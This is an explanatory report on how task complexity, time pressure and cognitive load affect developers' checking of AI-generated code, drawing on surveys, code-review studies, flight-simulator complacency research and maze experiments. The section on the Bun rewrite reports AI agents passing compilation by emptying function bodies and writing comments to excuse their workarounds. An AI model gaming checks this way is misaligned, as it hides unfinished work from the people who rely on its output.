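# Over-reliance on AI assistance in programming: how task complexity, time pressure and cognitive load affect the checking of generated code

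## What over-reliance on generated code is

Software developers now get much of their code from large language models, AI systems trained on text and source code that can turn a written request into a program. The code is often good but sometimes wrong, so someone has to check it. Researchers speak of over-reliance when a developer relies on such a tool with bad results, such as faulty code going into the product or the developer no longer understanding the program well enough to repair it. Many researchers and practitioners suspect that this happens most when the task is hard, the deadline is close or the developer's mental load is already high.

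### Three forms of assistance

Line completion came first. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) dates it to 2021–2023, when tools such as GitHub Copilot and TabNine suggested the rest of a line or function as the developer typed. The developer had to accept each suggestion before it entered the file, so they judged a small piece of code mid-thought. Chat assistants followed in 2023–2024. The developer describes the code in ordinary language and gets back a block of it. The block takes longer to read, and the developer also has to work out whether it matches the request.

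Since about 2024, developers have also used coding agents, systems that plan a change, edit files, run code and repeat these steps until they mark the task as done. *Agentic Education* (2026) describes the move from code completion to agents as changing the developer's role from driver to reviewer. It adds that the two kinds of tool are merging, since Copilot and similar products now have agent modes. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) cites a count of more than 456,000 proposed code changes from five agents in six months. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) includes the account of one practitioner who went from committing a few hundred lines a week to committing 10,000–20,000.

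A developer using an agent has to check both the finished change, which may span many files, and the actions the agent takes along the way, such as running commands or reading files that contain passwords. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use agents, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up. Those who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful about actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference that could be due to chance. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the figures are rough. Wu and colleagues also cite surveys in which 31% of developers used agents in 2025 and 59% did in April 2026.

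### A function that passes its test

Suppose an office wants to tidy up the bookings of a meeting room. Each booking is a pair of hours, and bookings that overlap or touch should become one. An assistant returns this Python function:

```python
def merge_bookings(bookings):
    """Join (start, end) bookings that overlap or touch."""
    merged = []
    for start, end in sorted(bookings):
        if merged and start <= merged[-1][1]:
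            first_start = merged[-1][0]
            merged[-1] = (first_start, end)
        else:
            merged.append((start, end))
    return merged
```

The function comes with one test, which checks that bookings for 9–11, 10–12 and 14–15 become 9–12 and 14–15, and it passes. But if someone books the room from 9 to 17 and adds a phone call from 10 to 11, the function returns 9–11, and the room looks free all afternoon. When the function joins two bookings, it keeps the end time of the one that started later, which is wrong whenever that one finishes first.

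A programmer who skims the code finds nothing wrong, because the name fits, the code sorts the bookings, and the loop looks familiar from other solutions to the same problem.

Running the function on this week's calendar would expose a crash or a garbled list. It would expose the real fault only if one booking lay inside another and the developer compared the output with the input, rather than just seeing that it looked neat. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites earlier work in which checking data by eye caught errors, and other work in which it made people overconfident in wrong results.

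Testing reveals the fault only if a test covers the right case, and the supplied test does not. A test with one booking inside another would reveal it in seconds, but the developer has to think of that case, and anyone who has thought of it has nearly found the fault already. To find the fault by close reading, the developer has to stop at the seventh line and ask whether `end` could be earlier than the end already stored. That takes perhaps a minute here, but in a change of several thousand lines the developer would need to spend that minute hundreds of times.

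Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, call this kind of fault, which passes the available checks and gives no outward sign, a silent defect. They contrast it with a visible failure, where the checks fail and the developer knows at once to look further. With a silent defect, the developer has to decide without any prompt that a passed test is not enough.

### Reliance, over-reliance and scrutiny

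Reliance is how much of a task's work a developer hands to an AI tool. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) count planning and verification as part of that work, along with writing the code. They define the offloading score as (*m* − *n*)/*m*, where *m* is the estimated number of steps an average person would have needed without the tool and *n* is the number of steps observed with it. If a task would have taken 200 steps by hand and took 120 with the tool, the score is 0.4.

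A high reliance score does not necessarily indicate a mistake. For example, a developer might ask for `merge_bookings`, test it with one booking inside another, and have the seventh line fixed. That developer has handed over nearly all the writing without losing anything. Calling reliance excessive requires naming the standard it fails to meet.

Over-reliance is most often judged by whether the accepted code is correct. In *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu (2024) describe the usual scheme, in which accepting a wrong output is over-reliance and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. They also point out that the scheme assumes someone knows the right answer and that an output is wholly right or wholly wrong. `merge_bookings` fits the second assumption badly, since it works for most calendars.

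Researchers also disagree about whether an unlucky decision counts as over-reliance. Fok and Weld, in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), distinguish outcome-graded reliance, judged by whether the AI turned out to be right, from strategy-graded reliance, judged by whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person. In an example of theirs that Passi and colleagues quote, the human is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time. An unsure person who defers to the AI and hits the rare error has over-relied when graded by outcome, but behaved sensibly when graded by strategy. Most studies grade by outcome, which suits experiments because an experimenter can plant a fault and count who accepts it. In this report, over-reliance also means reliance that leads to a bad result by a stated standard, whether or not the developer chose sensibly given what they knew at the time.

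The other standard is understanding, since a developer may ship correct code that they could not explain. Padmakumar and colleagues had 40 freelance developers build web applications with AI tools and then answer ten questions about how their own programs worked. Developers with higher offloading scores tended to give poorer answers, but the correlation was weak (−0.145). It was much stronger (−0.440) when the researchers excluded a cluster of eleven people who had relied heavily on AI and still answered well. The second figure deserves some caution because these people were excluded for not fitting the trend. Five of them had used the tool for features they did not know how to build, and one described going back and forth with it over the plan, so heavy use may leave understanding intact when developers use the tool to learn.

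*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes over-reliance from trust and dependence. Over-reliance is something a person does, whereas trust is an attitude, so a developer in a hurry may accept code they do not much trust. Dependence is a long-run pattern of letting the tool replace one's own judgment. Over-reliance and dependence can occur separately. In the survey for *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), most engineers rejected deploying generated code without review, but many turned to a language model before the documentation or a colleague.

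One common explanation of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour what an automated system suggests and to discount evidence against it. Psychologists studied it in pilots and doctors long before language models. They distinguish errors of commission, where a person follows bad advice, from errors of omission, where the system fails to flag a problem and the person misses it too. Accepting `merge_bookings` because the assistant wrote it would be an error of commission.

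Scrutiny, or checking, means reading, running, testing and questioning code to find out whether it is right. The literature has no settled word for this. Määttä, Arif and colleagues (2026) distinguish three candidates in *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?*, a registered report (a study plan published before the results). Verification, in the strict sense, is checking whether code meets its specification. `merge_bookings` fails verification because it does not do what its second line describes. Validation is checking whether the code meets the user's needs. The function could fail validation too if the office bills each booking separately and should never have asked for touching bookings to be joined. Evaluation is their own, broader term, which also covers quality and trustworthiness.

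In an earlier survey of 163 software professionals in Finland, the same team had used "validation" loosely to mean anything a person does to become more confident that the code matches their intent. Pilot participants found that word easier to understand. Under this definition, rerunning the supplied test counts as validation because it makes a developer more confident in `merge_bookings`, even though the test doesn't reveal the function's fault.

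### Task complexity, time pressure and cognitive load

Task complexity is how many interacting parts a task has. It can make code hard to write, hard to check, or both. A sudoku solver takes some thought to write, but anyone can check a finished grid. Time-zone code can be short and quick to write but very hard to verify. Time pressure means having less time than the developer would choose to take, whether the limit comes from an experiment or a deadline. Complexity and time pressure can each occur without the other. A developer may spend an unhurried month on a difficult database migration, or have five minutes to change a button's label.

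Cognitive load is the demand a task places on working memory and attention at a given moment. The idea comes from research on teaching, and *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas, 2019) sets out the current theory. Working memory can handle only a few new items at once, but this limit almost disappears for material already organised in long-term memory. The paper's example is the word "characteristics", which is a single item for a fluent reader and a mass of squiggles for someone still learning to read English. Load therefore depends on the person as well as the task. A developer who has merged time intervals many times sees one familiar pattern in the ten lines above, while a beginner has to keep track of the sort order, the stored end and the new end.

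The theory divides load into three parts:

- Intrinsic load comes from the material itself, from how many elements a person must hold in mind together, given what they already know. In `merge_bookings` it is the relation between start order and end times.
- Extraneous load comes from the way the material is presented. Misleading variable names add to it, and so does a change scattered over nine files.
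- Germane load is the working memory a person devotes to the intrinsic part, the effort that produces understanding.

In 1998, Sweller and colleagues treated germane load as replacing extraneous load when extraneous load fell. Total load should then have stayed constant, but many experiments found that it dropped. They now describe germane load as a shift of working memory from extraneous matters to intrinsic ones, which adds no load of its own.

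Cognitive load theory is a theory of learning, and its central prediction is that too much load hampers learning. The claim that an overloaded developer also checks generated code less needs separate evidence.

### How NASA-TLX works

Most studies that measure load ask people about it, usually with the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. NASA credits the questionnaire to Sandra Hart of its Ames Research Center, who developed it in the 1980s. After a task, people rate six aspects of it on scales that run from 0 to 100. In the full version they also go through all 15 possible pairs of the six and pick, each time, the one that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they pick an aspect, from 0 to 5, becomes its weight. NASA's manual then gives the score as the sum of ratings times weights, divided by 15. A developer who has just reviewed a long change in a hurry might answer like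 this:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Effort | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Temporal demand (felt time pressure) | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Performance (0 = good, 100 = poor) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Frustration | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 970, for a score of about 65. Many researchers skip the weights and take a plain average, which here gives 47.5. Hart's *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (2006) found 29 studies that compared the two versions. The unweighted version was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in others. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) argues for the weighted version because it yields more insight with a reasonable burden on participants.

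When studying how developers check code, the separate scales matter more than the total. A slow, difficult task and a rushed, easy one can produce the same overall score, so researchers need the ratings for mental and temporal demand to distinguish them. Hart also warns that ratings can diverge from performance, and that nobody has established a score above which workload is too high. A developer who gives a score of 65 therefore reports more load than one who gives a 50 under similar conditions, but the score doesn't establish that the developer was overloaded.

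### The claim and three views of it

Harder or more hurried tasks may raise programmers' cognitive load, leading them to check generated code less and miss more faults.

Any of these links may fail. An expert may find a complex task undemanding. A developer who feels the strain may slow down and check more carefully. The checks that someone drops may be ones that would have found nothing, such as a tenth run of the supplied test. Time pressure may also reduce checking directly, without any change in cognitive load. For example, a developer with five minutes left may skip the tests because they take six.

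On the first view, overloaded developers run out of attention and miss faults they would otherwise have caught. This resembles automation complacency, where people monitor an automated system less than its failure rate warrants. On the second, developers decide, more or less knowingly, that checking is not worth the effort. On the third, developers check demanding work more closely because its difficulty makes them more careful.

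All three appear to some extent in the interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held with 12 regular users of generative AI. One said that when they were really busy, they might not notice they had stopped thinking. Another was fully aware of having stopped and called it a problem of discipline. A third would not use the AI's output directly if the task was important, although importance is not the same as difficulty.

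## The view that overloaded developers run out of attention

On this view, overloaded developers still intend to check generated code, but they check less of it because other work takes up their attention. The strongest evidence comes from research in a flight simulator, so the case for this view depends heavily on how well that evidence applies to checking code.

### Complacency in a flight simulator

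Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people run a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic routine watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants were supposed to catch those themselves.

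The researchers varied the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching the routine's failures than those with changing reliability. But when monitoring was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability changed.

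The participants were able to spot the failures, but stopped spotting them when two other jobs needed their hands and eyes. This makes sense, because someone short of attention has to take it from one of their jobs, and only the automated one carries on without them.

The experiment compared constant reliability with changing reliability, and the constant group included people whose routine was constantly poor. The result is therefore not quite the same as "reliable automation makes people complacent", as it is often summarized. A likely explanation is that operators have no reason to look back at a routine that behaves the same way for 20 minutes. A coding tool that is right nearly every time is also predictable, so the result is still relevant to good tools, though less directly than the summary suggests.

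Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments that followed. They concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it. They also found that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. They argued that attention is central to both complacency and automation bias.

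A manager who worries about generated code will probably ask senior people to review it, remind everyone to be careful, or add a second reviewer. If Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusions hold for programming, there is reason to doubt that any of these would be enough. Experience should still help in one way, since an expert reads familiar code with less effort and has more attention to spare, but the review implies that expertise doesn't make anyone immune.

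### How the same thing could happen with code

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add room bookings to an office website and answers messages while the agent works. The agent returns 2,000 lines of code across 14 files. One file contains `merge_bookings`, which wrongly frees the room for the afternoon when a short booking falls inside a long one.

Coding agents write code faster than anyone can read it. At five seconds a line, which is quick for unfamiliar code, 2,000 lines take almost three hours to read. An agent could write several more changes in that time. Adding reviewers increases review capacity only in proportion to their number, while an agent can multiply each developer's output. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that practitioners' accounts usually start from this mismatch between output and review capacity.

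Next, reading the code fills working memory. Someone who wrote a function by hand knows why each line is there, but no person formed the intention behind generated code, so the reader has to reconstruct it. Several practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' material name this as the reason such code is harder to review. The developer has to follow the logic of `merge_bookings` while remembering what the other 13 files expect it to return. If a message interrupts, the developer forgets some of this and has to reread the function or carry on without it.

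Finally, the developer falls back on signs that take little attention to read, such as sensible names, a comment at the top and a passing test. Agarwal and colleagues call this surface plausibility and propose that it makes reviews shallower. One practitioner quoted in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) described opening an AI-assisted change, noticing how polished it looked, and having a "lizard brain" reaction that it seemed fine. A language model can produce polished code whether or not the logic is right, so polish is a poor guide to correctness. In the example, the developer approves the change, and the room wrongly appears free all afternoon.

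Each step is plausible and has some support, from working memory research for the second step and mostly from practitioners' own accounts for the others. But to establish the whole sequence, researchers would have to raise developers' load and show that they then miss more faults. The experiments on time limits and measured load try to do this.

### Four engineers and an agent

Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, watched four software engineers from a large company in the Philippines work with an agent from start to finish. The engineers had between less than a year and more than ten years of experience. They used Cline, an open-source agent that proposes a plan and, once the user is satisfied with it, writes and runs the code. The task was a script to find the one Excel file in a folder that had a "dashboard" sheet, copy three columns from it, and create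 a new workbook. They had no time limit.

Three of the four looked through the files before giving Cline the task and read its plan closely. The fourth skimmed to save time. Once Cline was working and text was streaming down the screen, two of the four looked around the room and were quick to tell Cline to go on to the next step, although they had a lot of text still to read. The paper takes its title from another of the four.

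By the end, the engineers were checking the spreadsheet more than the code. When the new Excel file looked right, nobody changed the script. One engineer said "It worked", and another said "I trust Cline". The researchers then blocked access to the editor and asked questions about the code. None of the four engineers could correctly say how many functions the script had. Two could summarise what the first function did. Two could analyse the code adequately and felt confident that it would handle unusual cases.

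Catalan and colleagues attribute the drop in engagement to the amount of text, which they treat as extraneous load. That may be right, but the study can't show it, because it had no comparison group that worked with less text or without an agent, and it did not vary the difficulty of the task. The four participants could also have lost interest in a single, fairly routine task. Asking for the number of functions is also an odd test of scrutiny, because an engineer who had tried the script on a dozen awkward spreadsheets might not know the answer. The question about what the first function did is more informative, and half of the participants answered it correctly.

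Their own description of the engineers' strategy also does not quite fit the idea that attention ran out. They call the strategy greedy, meaning that engineers start with the easiest check that could confirm the task is finished and look deeper only if that fails. This sounds at least partly like a decision about effort, as in the cost-benefit account.

### What working teams report

Most of the evidence from real projects concerns code review, in which a colleague reads a proposed change, called a pull request, before it joins the shared code. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads. They then surveyed 2,590 others there in July and August 2026. Some respondents rated how often they ran into various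 problems, and those who had worked in software before AI-assisted authoring also compared the periods before and after it.

| Reviewers' experience | At least half the time | More often than before | Less often than before |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| They felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| They reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
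| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |

Fifty-six percent of respondents agreed that code review drained them more than it used to, while 24% disagreed, and 53% said they had less patience and focus for it. One interviewee "no longer had patience to sit and read line by line". Another described a change that fixed the intended problem but broke the way nearly everyone views their mail, which the team noticed only after the change had gone in.

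The row on thoroughness is the best evidence here for the attention view, because these reviewers were less thorough than they wanted to be. Someone who had calmly decided that a change needed only a glance would have no reason to complain. But a reviewer who knowingly approves a change because a colleague is waiting would give the same answer. One interviewee described that pressure: "People are in a rush—they want an approval, they don't want a review".

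The interviews give another reason why reviewers may find it hard to save attention for the changes that need it. Reviewers used to check code less closely when it came from colleagues whose code usually worked. Now they often can't tell how involved the author was in a change, so one interviewee said that every change needs the scrutiny an intern's would get. Among respondents, 56% said that keeping up with reviews had become harder.

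Some of the results fit the view less well. Respondents reported no clear change in how often code was merged without a review they had wanted to give. Most (71%) said their reviews had shifted towards design and intent, which may be a sensible use of limited attention if tools catch the small errors. Of those asked about AI review tools, 78% thought the tools had improved their reviews. Yet people who used AI for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. Newman and colleagues suspect that heavy workloads lead people to use the tools. All of these results depend on memory and self-assessment, and with a response rate of 9%, the survey may over-represent people with complaints.

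Agarwal and colleagues covered a much wider range of workplaces but learned less about each. They used a language model to label the claims in 3,100 public documents, a mix of articles and Reddit threads, then used the labels to build a theory of how coding agents affect review, with 26 factors and 67 links between them. In the theory, a heavier review load makes reviews shallower directly, because people skim, and indirectly, because tired people care less about doing them well. Distrust has the opposite effect, as reviewers who distrust AI code, such as one who read every line "like it's a puzzle", read it more closely and catch more.

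They present this as a theory to test, and it needs testing because the documents overrepresent vocal early adopters and companies with something to sell. Their own data from GitHub, the code-hosting site, also complicate it. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to around 14%, about the same as for human-written ones. If growing volume simply exhausted reviewers, one would expect the share to rise. Still, a pull request counts as reviewed no matter how briefly someone looked at it, and in 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, only the developer who had set the agent to work examined the code, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones.

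Tavantzis and colleagues found many of the same complaints in 76 practitioner sources. They studied cognitive debt, the gap between what people understand about a program and what they need to understand to work on it. According to one source, when developers have more generated code than they have time to review deeply, they usually review it less thoroughly. Another says that "Deadline pressure always favors speed". The agreement with Agarwal and colleagues is weaker evidence than it might seem, because both teams drew on public writing from the same two years and may well have read some of the same posts. Tavantzis and colleagues did not report how often each complaint came up, because they aimed only to describe the accounts.

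Tavantzis and colleagues also describe how the problem could grow. A developer who approves a change without understanding it understands the program less well when the next change arrives. That change is then harder to follow, so it takes more attention and makes another shallow review more likely. One writer in their material described getting lost in their own projects after accepting a series of generated features without review. Tavantzis and colleagues say that researchers have yet to investigate this loop. If it exists, short experiments would tend to understate the problem, because participants arrive fresh and leave before gaps in their understanding accumulate.

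LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, asked 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe more directly how well people understand the code they approve (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…*). In the survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. Yet 58% said they understood the code's intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

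Developers can evidently review code without following all of it, so statistics on how many changes get reviewed should be treated with care. In the same survey, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and has an interest in that finding. It is less clear how CodeRabbit would benefit from the finding that 82% still review by hand.

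### Porting Bun in 11 days

The volume of generated code can far exceed what any reviewer could read. Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, has over 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and that the translation took 11 days. He supervised as many as 64 copies of Claude, which at their peak wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, so he isn't a neutral source.

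The finished pull request added more than a million lines. Someone reading one line every two seconds, without sleeping, would need 23 days to get through it. Sumner relied on other kinds of checking:

- Bun already had a test suite with about a million assertions, or individual checks. It was written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on the old version and the new one.
- At least two further copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the change itself, without the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and Sumner's instructions told them to assume it was wrong.
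- Sumner read through the output for most of the 11 days. When he saw a fault, he usually changed the instructions that had led to it instead of correcting the code by hand.

The reviewing copies caught some faults that a tired human could easily miss. In one case, the new code set a library to close a connection later but freed the connection's memory immediately, so the library would have used memory that was no longer valid. The code compiled and looked plausible. Sumner, reading the code himself, noticed at one stage that the agents were getting files to compile by leaving out the contents of functions, and were writing long comments to excuse their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and a few hours later the problem had gone. Two days after the first run on Bun's test servers, failing test files had dropped from 972 to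 23, and the suite eventually passed on all six platforms.

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley, who created Zig and had fallen out with the Bun team, asks why a test suite that had missed so many bugs in the old code should be good enough for a million unreviewed lines of new code (Kelley, 2026). This is a fair objection to anyone who takes a passing suite as proof. The tests only had to show that the new version behaved like the old one, which is easier than what tests usually have to show, and Rust's compiler catches many of the memory faults that had plagued Bun. But a new fault could still go unnoticed wherever the tests had a gap.

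By July, Willison (2026) had found the Rust version inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which suggests it was already running on millions of devices. Such wide use reveals crashes quickly, but silent defects can take much longer to find.

Few teams could copy the method. Gergely writes in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that it takes an extremely robust test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, and he puts the price at $165,000 at Anthropic's public rates. Without such tests, a team that generates code at this speed can judge it by little more than how it looks.

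The port is good evidence of how much code one person can now be responsible for. It is weaker evidence that attention runs out, because Sumner knew from the start that he could not read everything and planned accordingly. Still, his position resembled that of Parasuraman and colleagues' participants in the flight simulator. Automated reviewers looked for faults, and he had to notice what they missed while also keeping 64 agents from interfering with each other. The participants had trouble with a far simpler version of that job after 20 minutes.

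### Programmers can run the code

The comparison between pilots and programmers is weak because a lapse of attention does less damage in programming. Someone watching dials has to notice a malfunction while it is showing, but a programmer can stop, run the program, write another test, or reread the same lines the next morning. The simulator results may therefore overstate how helpless developers are.

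This is a strong objection for faults that show up when the program runs. The engineer in the Cline study who refused to read all of the text still noticed that the output was inconsistent, and kept giving clearer instructions until it was right.

Being able to run tests helps much less with silent defects such as the one in `merge_bookings`. An overloaded developer has to think of a case that would reveal the defect, and other work has already used up the attention this takes.

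Programmers are also handing over more of the running and testing. If an agent writes the tests, runs them and reports that they passed, the developer is back to watching an automatic monitor. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 93% of respondents had seen an AI review bot comment on changes they were reviewing. Some interviewees who trusted AI review to deal with defects said they could now concentrate on larger questions with less worry. This division of labour may be sensible, but it resembles the arrangement in which Parasuraman and colleagues found complacency, where a machine looks for faults and a busy person is responsible for the ones it misses.

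### Too little to do

Attention can also fail because a person has too little to do. Young and Stanton propose in *Attention and automation* that attentional capacity shrinks when the workload falls, so someone with an easy job has less attention available when something goes wrong. A developer who misses a fault after watching an agent work for ten minutes might therefore be underloaded rather than overloaded.

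The Cline study fits the boredom explanation rather well. The engineers had no deadline and no other task, and two of them were looking around the room. They hardly seem overloaded, even if a great deal of text was going past on the screen. The simulator experiment suggests the opposite, because participants who only had to monitor had the least to do and were very good at it. However, they spent only half an hour in a laboratory, so boredom may not have had time to set in as it might over months of supervising agents.

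The two explanations lead to opposite advice. A team that believes its reviewers are overloaded should give them smaller changes and fewer interruptions. Bored reviewers may do better with more to do, such as writing part of the code themselves or predicting a test's result before they run it.

Working with agents can leave a developer bored and then overloaded within an hour. The developer has nothing to do while the agent works, and may then have 2,000 lines of code to check. Some will start a second agent while they wait, which relieves the boredom but doubles the amount of code to read. To find out whether boredom or overload leads developers to miss faults, researchers would need to know how heavy a developer's workload was around the time they missed one. In their questionnaire, Catalan and colleagues asked the engineers about what they remembered and understood, but did not ask them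 to rate their workload.

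## The view that developers check only as much as seems worthwhile

A developer with attention to spare may still skip a check that seems to take more effort than it is worth. On this view, people decide how much to check by weighing the effort against the likely benefit. Over-reliance should then fall when checking gets easier or when mistakes have worse consequences. Researchers have tested both predictions, though with mazes rather than code.

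### Five experiments with mazes

Earlier research had found that explaining an AI system's answers did little to help people catch its mistakes. Some researchers blamed fixed habits of human thinking. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) suspected instead that the explanations had not saved people much work. In their account, a person can engage with a task, by doing it alone or by verifying the AI's answer, or can just accept the answer. People weigh the effort of engaging against what they would gain from it, often unconsciously. An explanation that takes as long to follow as the task itself does not make engaging more worthwhile.

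In their experiments, participants had to work out which of a maze's four exits the path from the start led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit. Its accuracy was usually 80%, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in a pilot. Easy mazes were 10 squares by 10, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's route to the exit as an explanation, either highlighted on the maze or written beside it as a list of steps ("left, up, right…"). When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. The researchers counted how often people accepted wrong suggestions. They recruited 731 people online and paid each $4 for about 20 minutes, plus bonuses in studies 4 and 5.

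| Study | Participants | What the researchers compared | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Suggestion alone or with a highlighted route, in all three sizes of maze | Without a route, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones. The route helped only in hard mazes. |
| 2 | 340 (170 from study 1) | Highlighted or written route | People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with the highlighted route, in both medium and hard mazes. |
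| 3 | 286 (255 from studies 1 and 2) | Five displays in hard mazes, one of which turned the route blue once it had crossed a wall | None of the 15 people who saw the blue route accepted a wrong suggestion. |
| 4 | 114 | A bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each hard maze solved | People accepted fewer wrong suggestions for the larger bonus. |
| 5 | 76 | How much pay people would give up to see a route | They gave up more in medium mazes than in easy ones, and more for a highlighted route than for a written one. |

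In study 5, participants could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the suggestion, or fewer credits for solving it with a route as well. The lower offer started at 50 credits and changed after each choice to approach the point where the participant had no preference between the two options. On average, people valued a route about 17 credits more in medium mazes than in easy ones, and a highlighted route about 19 credits more than a written one. These sums were small, since 100 credits were worth at most 10 cents.

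Most of the predictions held. Easier explanations and larger bonuses both reduced over-reliance, and people valued explanations more when they were easy to read or came with a harder maze. The prediction that explanations would help more as tasks got harder held only in part, because the researchers found no benefit in medium mazes, where they had also expected one. They had also expected people who enjoy demanding thinking to respond differently to explanations in hard mazes, but found no sign of this.

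The bonus result is the best evidence that people were choosing how much to check. In study 1, someone who searched a medium maze, got lost and settled for the AI's exit counted the same as someone who never looked, so larger mazes may have produced more honest mistakes as well as more shortcuts. The bonus didn't change the size of the mazes, yet the same people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a right answer paid more.

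Before the maze studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues had planned two similar studies with questions about Wikipedia passages, but stopped them early when no large effect appeared. They think the hard version, with five paragraphs instead of one, was too easy to skim. This is plausible, since many participants said they had skimmed. Their explanation also suggests that the effect may be hard to see unless tasks differ greatly in difficulty.

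Code rarely comes with a sign of an error as clear as a line through a maze wall. The nearest equivalent is a failing test. If an assistant explains in a paragraph how `merge_bookings` works, the developer still has to match the words to the code, much as participants had to match written directions to the maze. Those directions did no better than having no explanation.

### When a check is worth its cost

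A simple rule makes the account easier to apply to code. It is only an illustration, and developers are unlikely to do the sum in their heads. A check is worth doing when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where:

- *p* is the chance that the code is wrong
- *d* is the chance that the check finds the fault, if there is one
- *L* is the cost of shipping the fault
- *c* is the cost of the check.

Suppose one change in ten is faulty, a check finds 60% of faults, and an undetected fault takes five hours to trace and repair. The check saves 0.1 × 0.6 × 5 = 0.3 hours on average, so it is worthwhile only if it takes less than 18 minutes.

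The value of *d* depends on the check. For the fault in `merge_bookings`, *d* is zero with the supplied test and close to 1 with a test that has one booking inside another.

The table below keeps *L* at five hours and changes the other values. All the numbers are invented.

| Situation | *p* | *d* | Check is worth up to | Check costs | Worth doing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine change | 0.1 | 0.6 | 18 min | 10 min | Yes |
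| Complex change that is hard to follow | 0.3 | 0.3 | 27 min | 40 min | No |
| Complex change with good tests | 0.3 | 0.6 | 54 min | 40 min | Yes |
| Routine change, with a deadline that makes each minute count double | 0.1 | 0.6 | 18 min | 20 min | No |
| Routine change from a more reliable model | 0.02 | 0.6 | 3.6 min | 10 min | No |

Complexity gives the model more to get wrong, which raises *p*, and gives the developer more to read, which raises *c*. It may also lower *d*, because a reader who can't follow the code will miss more of its faults. *L* may rise too if other parts of the program depend on the change. The rule alone therefore doesn't determine whether developers check less on hard tasks. In the table, the two complex changes are equally likely to be faulty and take equally long to check, but only the one with good tests is worth checking.

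A deadline mainly raises *c*, because a minute spent checking can't be spent finishing the work. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention clinicians who had no time to study an AI's explanation for each patient and asked instead for evidence that the tool had passed clinical validation. A hurried check may also find less. The effect on *L* depends on what the deadline is for. A fault in a demonstration that the team will throw away tomorrow may do no harm, while one in a release to customers could lose the team far more than five hours.

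A more reliable model lowers *p*, so fewer checks are worth doing. Measured over-reliance can then rise even though fewer faults get through. Out of 100 routine changes from the older model in the table, ten are faulty, and checking catches six of them. The newer model produces only two faulty changes in 100, but both get through because the developer has stopped checking. Over-reliance, usually measured as the share of faulty changes accepted, rises from 40% to 100%, while the number of faults shipped falls from four to two.

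The saving disappears if the developer uses the wrong value of *p*. A model that is right 98% of the time overall may do much worse on an unusual task, and a developer who relies on the overall rate will check that task too little. Developers may also give a better model riskier work, which raises *L*.

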